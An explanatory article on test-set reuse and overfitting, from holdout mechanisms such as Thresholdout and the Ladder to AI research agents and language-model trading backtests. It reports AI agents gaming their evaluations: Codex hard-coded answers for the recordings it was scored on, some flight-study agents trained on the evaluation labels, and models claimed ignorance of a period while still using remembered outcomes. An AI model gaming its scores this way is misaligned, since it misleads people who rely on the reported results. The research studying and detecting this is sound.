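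The figure follows from arithmetic. By chance, about 32% of attributes have a correlation with the labels larger than one standard error in each half of the data, and half of those that pass in both halves have the same sign in both, which leaves 10,000 × 0.32 × 0.32 / 2 ≈ 500. Their chance correlation with the holdout labels averages 0.0153. In a vote, these correlations add up to 500 × 0.0153 ≈ 7.6, while the standard deviation is √500 ≈ 22.4, so the vote is right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4) ≈ 0.63. The best of 10,000 independent random guessers would score only about 52% on the same holdout, because its score reflects the luck of a single guesser, whereas the vote combines hundreds of chance correlations.

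Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the model's scores on the training set and the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, 0.04 in the experiment, it reports the training score. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
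4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single holdout example affects the answers much. In the random-label experiment, the algorithm prevented overfitting, although a reported score could still be off by up to 0.04. An analyst can ask a vast number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler mechanism for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The mechanism announces a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

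To test the Ladder, they simulated an attack that needs no machine learning. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that are at least half right, and then submits their majority vote. By the same arithmetic as above, 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 hidden labels would produce a score of about 61%. An ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score, while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed near 50%. The Ladder's score was only slightly off, because most random submissions fail to beat the previous best and so give the attacker no information.

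With k submissions and n labels, the attack can increase an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 labels, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

### The explorer and the reproducer

These attacks are worst cases. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) examined what AI agents do in ordinary use. An "explorer", a Claude Opus model, ran the loop and saw only the validation score of each model it trained. At each new best score, a second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" then had to build the model from that prompt, some starter code and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code and notes. One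 prompt gave little more than an image network's layer sizes, learning rate and batch size.

The reproducer succeeded if its validation score was within 5% of the explorer's. The table shows the results for 32-token prompts.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Successful reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify artificial gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
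| SST-2 | Judge whether a text is positive | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort images into 10 classes | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Sort images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In total, 38 of 41 attempts succeeded. Reproducers with an empty prompt did about as well as the explorer's first model, so the later gains came from the prompts.

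The 5% tolerance is generous, since at the 94% accuracy that explorers reached on CIFAR-10, it allows a shortfall of 4.7 percentage points, enough to hide the loss of several small improvements. Scores on a separate holdout that the explorers never saw are better evidence against overfitting, because they closely followed the validation scores on all eight datasets.

Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the Ladder, in which the explorer saw only whether a model had beaten the previous best. Explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. The explorers seem to have been choosing between strategies whose effects were large enough that exact scores hardly mattered.

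### Why a short prompt carries little luck

Suppose someone lists every possible prompt before collecting the validation data. With the training data and any random choices fixed, each prompt leads to one model, so a list of M prompts gives M models. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model's score on n validation examples differs from its true value by more than

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

This holds even if the agent picks the luckiest prompt on the list. A shorter prompt means a smaller M and so less room for luck. Memorizing the answers to 5,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes 5,000 bits, while a 32-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 530.

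Taken literally, the formula guarantees little, since it allows an error of about 20 percentage points for 32 tokens and 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense, while real prompts use a small technical vocabulary. The bound also assumes that the validation data was not in the language model's training data. The one-bit experiment gives a much tighter guarantee, because with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, only about 14 million feedback records could lead to the seventh improvement. The guaranteed margins for the five classification datasets were between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

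Luck can still raise a short prompt's score, for example if the prompt includes a random seed that happened to score well. Bailey and colleagues tried 55,000 combinations of trading rule settings on random prices. Each could be written in 16 bits, yet the winners were worthless. A short description limits the inflation from luck to a few standard errors, so the damage depends on how large a standard error is.

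### Why reuse did less damage than in trading

The best score among 55,000 independent candidates with no skill is about 4.3 standard errors above its true value. That gap is a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 on ten years of returns, but only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for an image classifier that is 94% accurate and tested on 5,000 images. Traders can't collect more past years the way developers can often collect more images.

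Differences between machine learning models also tend to be large compared with the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) describe 312 runs in which they had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the results on a million flights that the agents never saw, using the probability that a model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Repeated runs of the same agent and model typically varied by 0.0107, while the standard error of the score was about 0.0005. In trading, by contrast, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero after ten years.

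Signals can be weak in machine learning too, especially when the starting point is already good. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe an agent that produced two versions of a wildfire model. The versions' overall scores differed by 0.0007, which is within the noise, but the higher-scoring version was much worse at predicting fires in northern forests. An agent choosing by overall score would have picked that version.

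Similarity between candidates further reduces the damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition on judging photo quality and found little overfitting. The best submissions failed on roughly the same photos, so chance affected their scores in much the same way, as it does for variants of one trading rule. Blum and Hardt also suggest that many researchers use a holdout only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous one, which would mean they already follow the Ladder's rule unknowingly.

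Larger surveys have found similar results. Bertran and colleagues recount a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and others built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after the original test sets had been reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. Another 2019 study, of more than 100 competitions, found little sign of substantial overfitting.

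But a large test set doesn't protect against change over time. The agents in the flight experiment had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the holdout. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. More flights from 2006 would not have revealed this drop, just as more data from before 1987 would not have shown that the best moving-average rule was about to stop working.

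### Frequent false promotions, small losses

Even when reuse does little harm to the final model, many of the steps toward it may be mistakes. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model spent 200 rounds proposing up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest land. A promotion is a change that replaces the current version, and Sun and colleagues called it false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

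They compared several promotion rules on the same 2,000 evaluation examples, with 30 runs for each rule. One rule promoted the highest-scoring candidate whenever it beat the current version, and 75 of its roughly 390 promotions were false. Yet the final programs were 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the starting one, and the evaluation set overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. Most false promotions must have done little damage, and some may have been real gains too small to show up on the separate examples.

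Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, made no false promotions and reached nearly the same improvement, 7.02 points. REUSE tells the language model only which candidate, if any, it has promoted. It then treats every possible sequence of past decisions as a set of trials and divides a total error probability among them. A simpler rule that divided the error probability evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false promotions but gained only 2.35 points.

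The difference comes largely from when each method is strict. With a total error probability of 5%, REUSE allows an error probability of 0.0016 for each comparison in the first round, 50 times as much as the even split. By round 100, after three promotions, it allows less than one in a quadrillion. This suits a search whose large improvements come early, as they did here. It would work less well for a search with a late breakthrough, unless the breakthrough were very large.

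### Private variants on a public leaderboard

AI developers, like traders, do not always report every trial. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could test many variants privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high.

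In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, thanked the researchers for their feedback but disputed the size of the problem. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena objected that it is unrealistic to treat variants as equally good because they often differ in ability. The company, now called Arena, also said that all companies may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

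Both sides are partly right. Choosing the best of 27 different models is a sensible use of a test, and new votes after release do reduce the effect of luck on the score. If a model's first 2,000 votes were lucky and 8,000 ordinary votes follow, a fifth of the original inflation remains in the average. But a company that announces a score soon after private testing benefits from most of the inflation. Publishing the scores of all variants, as the researchers proposed, would let readers correct for it themselves.

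Tuning a model to the kind of question asked on the Arena also gives it an advantage that new votes do not remove. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that access to even limited additional data from the Arena could raise performance on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. The advantage lasts as long as the leaderboard uses such questions, whether or not the model is better at anything else. This is a fixed flaw if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability.

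### From lucky scores to copied answers

An agent that can read the scored examples can put the answers into its work, as well as pick lucky candidates. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score no matter what. For some datasets they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorizing more rewarding.

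In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the unseen holdout. The agents had mostly trained their models on the validation examples. Reproducers with a 128-token prompt matched none of these 38 scores and failed to match 6 of the other 64. The experiment changed the instructions and the access together, so it doesn't show how often the instruction alone would cause overfitting.

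In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), memorizing appeared without such pressure. The task was to take an error-prone computer transcript of a Quran recitation, identify the verses, and divide the transcript by verse. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour, with the same instructions and 258 recordings. The score added up the errors, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

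Claude Code refused to write special rules for single recordings and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex reached a better score, 0.007, but much of its advantage came from such rules. For example, one of its programs paired a garbled transcript with the number of the correct verse. Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers could count these numbers in the finished programs. They found between 19 and 41 in Codex's programs and none in Claude Code's, though a few may have had a legitimate use.

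The setup had made this easy. The agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with, and the report on each failure printed the correct verses. The instructions didn't forbid using them. For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues hid 107 of the recordings, told the agents so, removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's programs then contained no verse numbers. Because all four changes were made at once, it isn't clear which of them mattered most.

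On the hidden recordings, Codex had a lower error than Claude Code in finding and dividing verses (0.085 against 0.121). The agent that had memorized answers was therefore also good at writing a general program. One Codex run did worse overall because it mistook ordinary speech for recitation. The hidden set had only two recordings of ordinary speech, so that one mistake worsened its score by 0.5. These results describe the programs and don't establish a lasting difference between the two products, because each agent had only three runs on one task.

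Luck and use of the scored data differ in what information reaches the finished program. Selection by score passes on only which candidates did well, while a table of verse numbers, or a model trained on validation examples, contains the answers themselves. A reviewer can tell the two apart by reading the code, without knowing what the agent intended, even when the agent has left the scoring program alone.

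Testing on a hidden holdout does not always reveal that an agent broke the rules on data. In the flight experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five of the 10 had trained on the labeled evaluation file and did better on the hidden flights than any run that followed the rules, probably because the file gave them more examples from the right year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these runs by tracing how each finished program used the evaluation labels.

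## Language models that search for trading strategies

A language model can read prices and news and choose each trade, or it can propose trading rules and backtest them, much as the research agents in the previous section did with machine learning programs. Either way, if the model was trained on text written after the test period, its trades or rules may reflect what happened during that period. The backtest then uses future information even if every price and headline in the data feed is correctly dated.

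### Remembered outcomes

On July 28, 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose roughly 318% the next day. A researcher running a backtest might give a language model the headline and ask whether the shares will rise. If the model's training text included later coverage of the jump, a correct answer is no evidence that the model can predict how news will affect share prices.

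Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, looked for such memories by leaving the news out. They gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the shares went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. From the probability of each answer they computed a recall score:

L = P(up) + P(down)

The model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on July 29, 2020. The average score was clearly positive for the years before the model's training data ended in December 2023 and almost zero for the year after.

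A high L does not show that memory affected a forecast. To test for that, Gao and colleagues had the model make a separate forecast F from each headline and fitted the equation

next-day return = β₀ + β₁F + β₂L + β₃(F × L) + error

A positive β₃ means that the forecasts work better where the model recalls more. Within the training period, raising L by one standard deviation made the headline forecast about 32% stronger as a predictor of returns. For forecasts of capital spending from earnings-call transcripts, the figure was 12%. Neither effect was significant after the training data ended. That fits the memory explanation, but L was then close to zero for nearly every company, so there was little variation for estimating β₃.

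L also counts confident wrong answers. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, interest rates and the economy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, yet its responses still indicated knowledge of facts from the next seven quarters. Its recall of share prices did contain some information, however. Gao and colleagues found that P(up) − P(down), which uses no news, predicted next-day returns within the training period.

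### From memory to profit

A model can remember a period without trading on what it remembers. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

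Wang then compared pairs of backtests, one showing the model real company names and dates and the other replacing them with codes. The runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more shares and less cash. Real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. In 91 runs of six models, none earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. A researcher therefore can't use a memory test to measure how inflated a backtest is.

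Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memory and see how much the result changed. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score. Their method, FinCAD, computes one set of scores from the full prompt, with its financial data, and another from a prompt that has only the company, the date, the task and an instruction designed to trigger recall. It then combines them:

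adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The strength α rises when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is for that company, and drops to zero when it is less confident.

Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 trading Nvidia shares from 2010 to 2020 without the correction, and into $237,000 with it. Across five very large companies, the correction reduced the final account value by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's training data ended, the correction left three of the five results unchanged and slightly raised the other two. For 2010–2020, it reduced the result by 27% for a mid-sized company and by 1% for a small one, as one would expect if the model had mostly memorized famous shares. A second model, Phi-4-14B, did not show this pattern.

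These cuts are a poor measure of memory. Buying Nvidia in 2010 and holding it would have produced $1,379,000, more than Qwen earned even with its memory intact. In a market that rises this much, anything that makes a model hold fewer shares lowers its result, whether or not it removes a memory. Ranking 11 models by Sharpe ratio gives somewhat better evidence. The correction raised the average rank correlation between the 2010–2020 results and the 2025 results from 0.78 to 0.85, so the corrected backtest was a better guide to later performance, but the gain is small given only 11 models and one later year.

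Some published profits disappear on retesting, even when the test does not correct for the language model's memory of the period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a testing system that covers two decades and includes companies that later left the exchange. It does not remove the models' memory of those years. They tested an agent called FinMem, which had a published Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over six months. When they reran the same months, the ratio was 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another, though the reruns could not match the originals exactly because earlier studies had left out details such as trading costs. On randomly chosen stocks over the longer period, FinMem's Sharpe ratio averaged −0.25, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding the same stocks.

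### Telling a model to ignore the future

A common precaution is to open the prompt with a line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023." Qian and colleagues tested this by offering each possible answer twice, once as a prediction and once with a claim to already know the outcome. The instruction cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. In one case, the researchers set the date to December 31, 2020, and asked where Intel's shares would close in January. GPT-5 chose the option that gave the correct price, $55.51, as a prediction, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

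Discarding the facts a model claims to know does not solve the problem either. Among the facts GPT-5 claimed not to know, it was right on 75% of those from the period it knew about and 33% of those from after that period.

A test on real forecasting questions gave a milder result. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each answer with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have done equally well on questions settled before and after their training data ended, but it closed 48% of the gap between the two groups.

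The later questions might have been harder, so the study also looked at questions settled in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions settled after both models' training data ended.

The two studies may have reached different results because they score different things. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened and gives it a probability of 95%, for a Brier score of 0.0025. When told to ignore the future, it lowers the probability to 70%, for a worse score of 0.09. The change looks like partial forgetting even though the model still rates the event as more likely than not. The test with dated facts counts only which answer the model picks, so this added caution would not change its score there.

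Reading the model's written reasoning is a weak safeguard. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, almost 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length did not refer to events after the set date, but those models had a larger gap than the other models, 0.097 against 0.067.

Researchers also hide company names. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) removed names, people, dates and price moves from news about large US companies, then asked commercial models to pick the right company from four in the same industry. They chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. In the FinCAD study, both hiding names and strengthening the instruction to ignore the future made the 2010–2020 rankings a worse predictor of the 2025 rankings. The correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.55 with hidden names and to 0.48 with the stronger instruction. Both changes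 probably altered how the models traded as well as what they recalled.

That leaves two cleaner options. One is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period, but the small models of this kind that Qian and colleagues tried scored near chance even on facts from before their training data ended. The other is to test on events from after the training data ended, which leaves only a short test period for any recent model.

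### A football season the models may remember

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had agents bet on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents received bookmakers' odds and decades of past results, built statistical models in a sandbox without internet access, and got new results after each matchday. All five language models lost money on average over five runs each. Average losses ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

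The season was over before these models were trained, so some of them could remember its results. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy instead of intuition, and warned that they would otherwise lose their whole bankroll. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that "the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away", and that this favored a bet on Manchester City. GPT-5.4 then followed its statistical model's recommendation.

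This instruction is easier to enforce than one to forget, because a reviewer can check whether each bet matches what the agent's program recommended. Grady and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents complied. But memory can also shape the program. The 2023–24 season had an unusually high 3.28 goals per match and only 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97. Football models often include an adjustment that raises the probability of a draw. An agent that remembered the season could leave the adjustment out, and to a reviewer this would look like an ordinary modeling choice.

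The losses make it unlikely that the agents were exploiting their memory well, but they might have lost even more without it. Bookmakers build a margin of around 5% into their odds, so a bettor without special knowledge should expect to lose.

Most agents ran simple backtests before the season. These often showed a profit that the agents then failed to make once the season began. In seven of the 25 runs, match results leaked into the agent's own backtest or prediction program.

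### A leak that passes every statistical test

An agent that searches for trading rules can benefit from both leaked data and the luck that comes with many trials. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system meant to prevent the leaks and count the trials.

The agent in this system assembles a strategy from approved features, such as a share's return over the past year, and approved ways of combining them and turning them into a portfolio. It writes no code, and the software returns an error for any invalid choice. None of the approved features uses later data, and every trade takes place at least a day after its signal. A single program evaluates every candidate and records it in a log that Gençay calls the trial ledger. Deflation, which sets a higher threshold for success as the number of trials grows, can then use the recorded count instead of the researcher's memory.

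The search used 453 large US stocks and the years 2017–2021. The agent never saw results for 2022–2025.

Gençay first tested whether statistics alone would catch a leak. He planted a strategy that used the next day's return, which the agent could not have selected. The table compares it with the best strategy the agent later found and with holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The last column gives the deflated Sharpe ratio, which must reach 0.95 to pass.

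| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted leak | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Agent's best find | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Buy and hold, as a single trial | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The planted strategy passes deflation because luck over many trials could not produce a ratio of 34.7. Testing on the out-of-sample years does not expose it either, because the data for those years also contain the next day's return. An estimate of the probability of overfitting would also miss the leak, as it would miss AlphaSector's timing error.

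A reader would catch this leak at a glance, because no real strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 35, but smaller leaks are harder to spot. Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* describes an AI agent that rebuilt nine published stock strategies and found a leak in ordinary price data. When a company splits its shares, each old share becomes several cheaper ones, and databases lower earlier prices to match. A low adjusted price in an old record can therefore reveal a later split, and companies usually split their shares after a large rise. A strategy that bought low-priced shares and bet against high-priced ones appeared to multiply its money about 500 times with adjusted prices, but lost nearly everything with the prices traders saw at the time. The leak added about 3.5 to the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio.

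An adjusted price looks harmless, so a careless reviewer could put it on a list of approved features. How well the list protects a search depends on how carefully reviewers check each entry.

One can also test the finished system by changing later data and checking whether anything earlier changes, as in the case of AlphaSector. Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones, and compared what the agent would have seen up to that date before and after the change. The check caught all 48 leaks when the chosen dates were days when the agent made decisions. It missed 12 when the dates were at fixed points in the period, including a leak of the next day's return. The check covers only what reaches the prompt, so it can't detect information the model has memorized.

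### The agent's best find

With the leak excluded, Gençay had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, propose 100 strategies, using prompts that rotated through 20 trading ideas. The ledger ended with 102 trials. The winning strategy combined a contrarian rule, which favors shares that have recently fallen, with a measure of unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, well above that of buying and holding.

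The bar after 102 trials was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, and the winning strategy had a ratio of 1.69. With five years of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, so the winner was (1.69 − 1.21)/0.45 ≈ 1.07 standard errors above the bar. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was therefore Φ(1.07) ≈ 0.86, below the required 0.95.

The result was close and depended on how similar trials are counted. The candidates used only 22 different combinations of features, and many differed only in their settings. Counting 22 independent trials and keeping the same spread of scores lowers the bar to about 0.93 and raises the deflated ratio to about 0.96, a narrow pass. Even with a complete ledger of the candidates the agent tried, it is unclear how many were really different.

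Over the four held-out years, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and the strategy gained 4.7% while buying and holding gained 40.8%.

The estimated probability of overfitting was only 0.01, but this does not show that the winning strategy was good. The measure only ranks the winner against the other candidates, and most of them lost money, so a poor strategy could still stay in the better half. The estimate also used only data from 2017–2021, so it could not reflect anything that changed afterward.

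In other searches, the same measure was a useful warning. Gençay ran the agent on 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, using 2007–2016 for the search and holding out 2017–2025. The estimated probability of overfitting was 0.80, and the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 in the search period to −0.23 in the held-out years. When a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the original stocks, the best Sharpe ratio it found was 0.44, which fell to −0.33 in the held-out years.

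Profit in the held-out years doesn't prove skill either. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% in the nine held-out years of the fund test. In five shorter searches on the stocks, GPT-4.1 kept finding the same type of strategy, and all five winners made money out of sample. Their Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 were close to the 0.60 from buying and holding, and none passed deflation. Because the five winners were near-copies tested on the same four years, their profits amount to little more than one result.

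### What four years can establish

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which many investors would be glad to have, needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. With four years of data, the observed ratio would have to be about 1.0 or higher. The 95% interval for the agent's best strategy ran from −0.80 to 1.14, so it could be worthless or moderately good. Gençay's system did not approve the strategy, but this does not show that the strategy has no edge. The system does not reject everything, since it approved buying and holding the S&P 500 when given nine years of data.

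Another weakness is that the stock list is a current one, with only eight companies that left the exchange during the period. Gençay argues that this makes active strategies look better than they are, so their failure is more convincing. That is plausible for the contrarian winner, but the list could have hidden a good strategy that bets against falling shares.

The approved features also limit what the agent can discover. In these searches, the features came only from prices and trading volume, not from news or company accounts.

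The list also does not control what the language model learned from its training text. GPT-4.1 could not select tomorrow's return as a feature, but it could propose a type of strategy because that text described how well the type had done. If the text covered part of 2022–2025, the held-out years were not entirely new to the agent, even though it never saw their results. The winner's collapse suggests that this knowledge gave the agent little help in this search. A later model with more recent training data might have learned more, and the ledger would record its proposals but not where they came from.

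## Quantopian's contest on simulated trades

Gençay's agent searched a simulator that one researcher controlled, whereas Quantopian, a Boston company, opened its simulator to anyone with a web browser and later offered prizes for the best results. John Fawcett and Jean Bredeche started the company in 2011 and raised $48.8 million, according to Business of Business. Users wrote trading programs and backtested them for free on minute-by-minute share prices. Quantopian hoped to invest outside money in the best programs and pay the users who wrote them part of the profit. By early 2020, it counted 12 million backtests.

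The contest began in February 2015. Quantopian backtested each entry and then ran it with simulated money on new prices as they arrived, a practice called paper trading. The first winner's program got a real $100,000 account to manage for six months (Quantopian, 2015). The winner would keep any profit and Quantopian would bear any loss, so entrants had little reason to avoid risky strategies.

### What 888 strategies showed

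Quantopian's staff could run users' finished programs on later prices to check how well backtests predicted later results. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, did this for 888 strategies with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16.

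Part of the weakness comes from the short later records. With six months of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only about 11% of the variation in the six-month results, and an unbiased four-year backtest would explain between 5% and 6%. The observed figure is lower still, but it doesn't show that backtests contain almost no information about skill.

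The study's other main finding was that the more backtests a user had run, the further the strategy's later Sharpe ratio fell short of the backtested one. This suggests selection more directly, because trying many variants and keeping the best would produce this pattern. But users may also have run more backtests on complicated strategies, which could have failed for other reasons.

Volatility, the largest past loss and whether a strategy was hedged predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation among strategies it had not been trained on. A portfolio of its picks had a later Sharpe ratio of 1.2, better than most random selections. But the model may have learned which type of strategy happened to do well in those months, according to the study's conclusions, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Quantopian's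 Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

In the forum thread *Q paper*, Wiecki advised users to run fewer backtests and hold back the latest six months of data for a single test at the end. A user asked whether Quantopian could ignore backtests and choose strategies by later performance alone. That would still be a search over many strategies, so the winner could simply be lucky. If all 888 strategies were independent and had no skill, the best Sharpe ratio over six months would average about 4.6.

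A rival platform, Quantiacs, did rank its entrants by out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. Guecioueur studied a dozen of its contests in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification* (2023) and found that the median entrant had a negative ratio in many of them. In most contests, the ratios of the middle half of entrants spanned at least two units. Luck alone would produce a span of about 1.9 units in a six-month contest, so the spread is weak evidence of skill. The same people did better as they gained experience, which is stronger evidence.

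### The first winner and the coin flips

Grant Kiehne, who won the first contest, described his method in *winning algo drops below $90K*. He searched Google for the shares that had done best during the backtest period and built his portfolio from them. This is look-ahead bias, as with the portfolio built from a later list of S&P 500 companies. He also tuned one setting to minimize the backtest's largest loss. Kiehne was open about his method and said that, under the rules at the time, entrants could only gain by improving the backtest.

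His program could only buy shares, and the market rose strongly in February. Real trading began on March 2, and the rise stopped. Quantopian shut the program down when the account eventually fell below $90,000.

Other entrants combined a "perfect backtest" with what Quantopian called a coin flip. An entrant could submit two programs that use known past prices to choose their trades up to the contest date. After that date, one bets that the market will rise and the other that it will fall. Both have superb backtests, and one is likely to do well in paper trading. The adviser who mailed opposite forecasts to different people used the same trick.

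Quantopian disqualified the entrants it caught and changed the scoring for April 2015. Entries now gained points for a low beta, a measure of how strongly returns move with the market. Quantopian also multiplied each entry's total score by a measure of how well the distribution of its daily returns in the backtest matched that in paper trading. This penalized a superb backtest followed by mediocre trading, but it could not penalize an entry that exploited the same flaw in both periods.

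### Two disqualifications in September 2015

Quantopian's *The Process of Naming The September Prize Winner* explains why the judges rejected two leading entries that August. They could not see the code, so they relied on each program's trades and returns.

The first program gained more than 20% in August on the leaderboard. When the judges ran it in one continuous backtest from July 2013, it lost 19% in the same month, so its behavior depended on when the test began. It also doubled both its bet on rising prices and the number of shares it held on the first day after the backtest period. A program written to behave differently once the contest started would do this, but a programming error might also cause it. The judges called the program unpredictable and did not accuse its author of cheating.

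The judges rejected the second program as overfit. Its July returns, just before the contest, were far higher than those of any other month. The judges used a Bayesian cone, which projects a range of plausible future returns from a program's earlier ones and widens with time. The program's returns had risen above that range. It did well in August too, which the judges attributed mostly to luck.

One user compared this to disqualifying a marathon runner for a fast last mile. The objection has some merit, since a good strategy can have an exceptional month. But a program fitted to recent data would also do best just before its submission date, and Quantopian was about to risk its own money. Another user asked whether the staff had invited the entrants to explain, and got no answer in the thread.

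The winning program had stayed inside its cone for three months. Kiehne asked whether it had beaten the other entries or whether 25 entries were statistically tied. With three months of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 2, so a tie was quite possible. Quantopian's *October Contest Changes* made all later contests six months long. The new rules also banned imported data files because the staff could not test programs that used them on other periods.

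### A high rank from almost no return

In 2017 a user complained in *Mystery at Contest 34/35...Case of Flawed Scoring System* about an entry that had led the contest for weeks while earning practically nothing. On a $10 million account, it would have earned about $32 a year. The table shows the entry's results on the seven measures, which had equal weight under the 2015 rules. The last column shows how each measure changes if an entrant shrinks every position.

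| Measure | Leader's figure | Rank | Effect of smaller positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 0.0003249% | 300 | Worse |
| Annual volatility | 0.00009459% | 1 | Better |
| Largest fall from a peak | 0.00003036% | 1 | Better |
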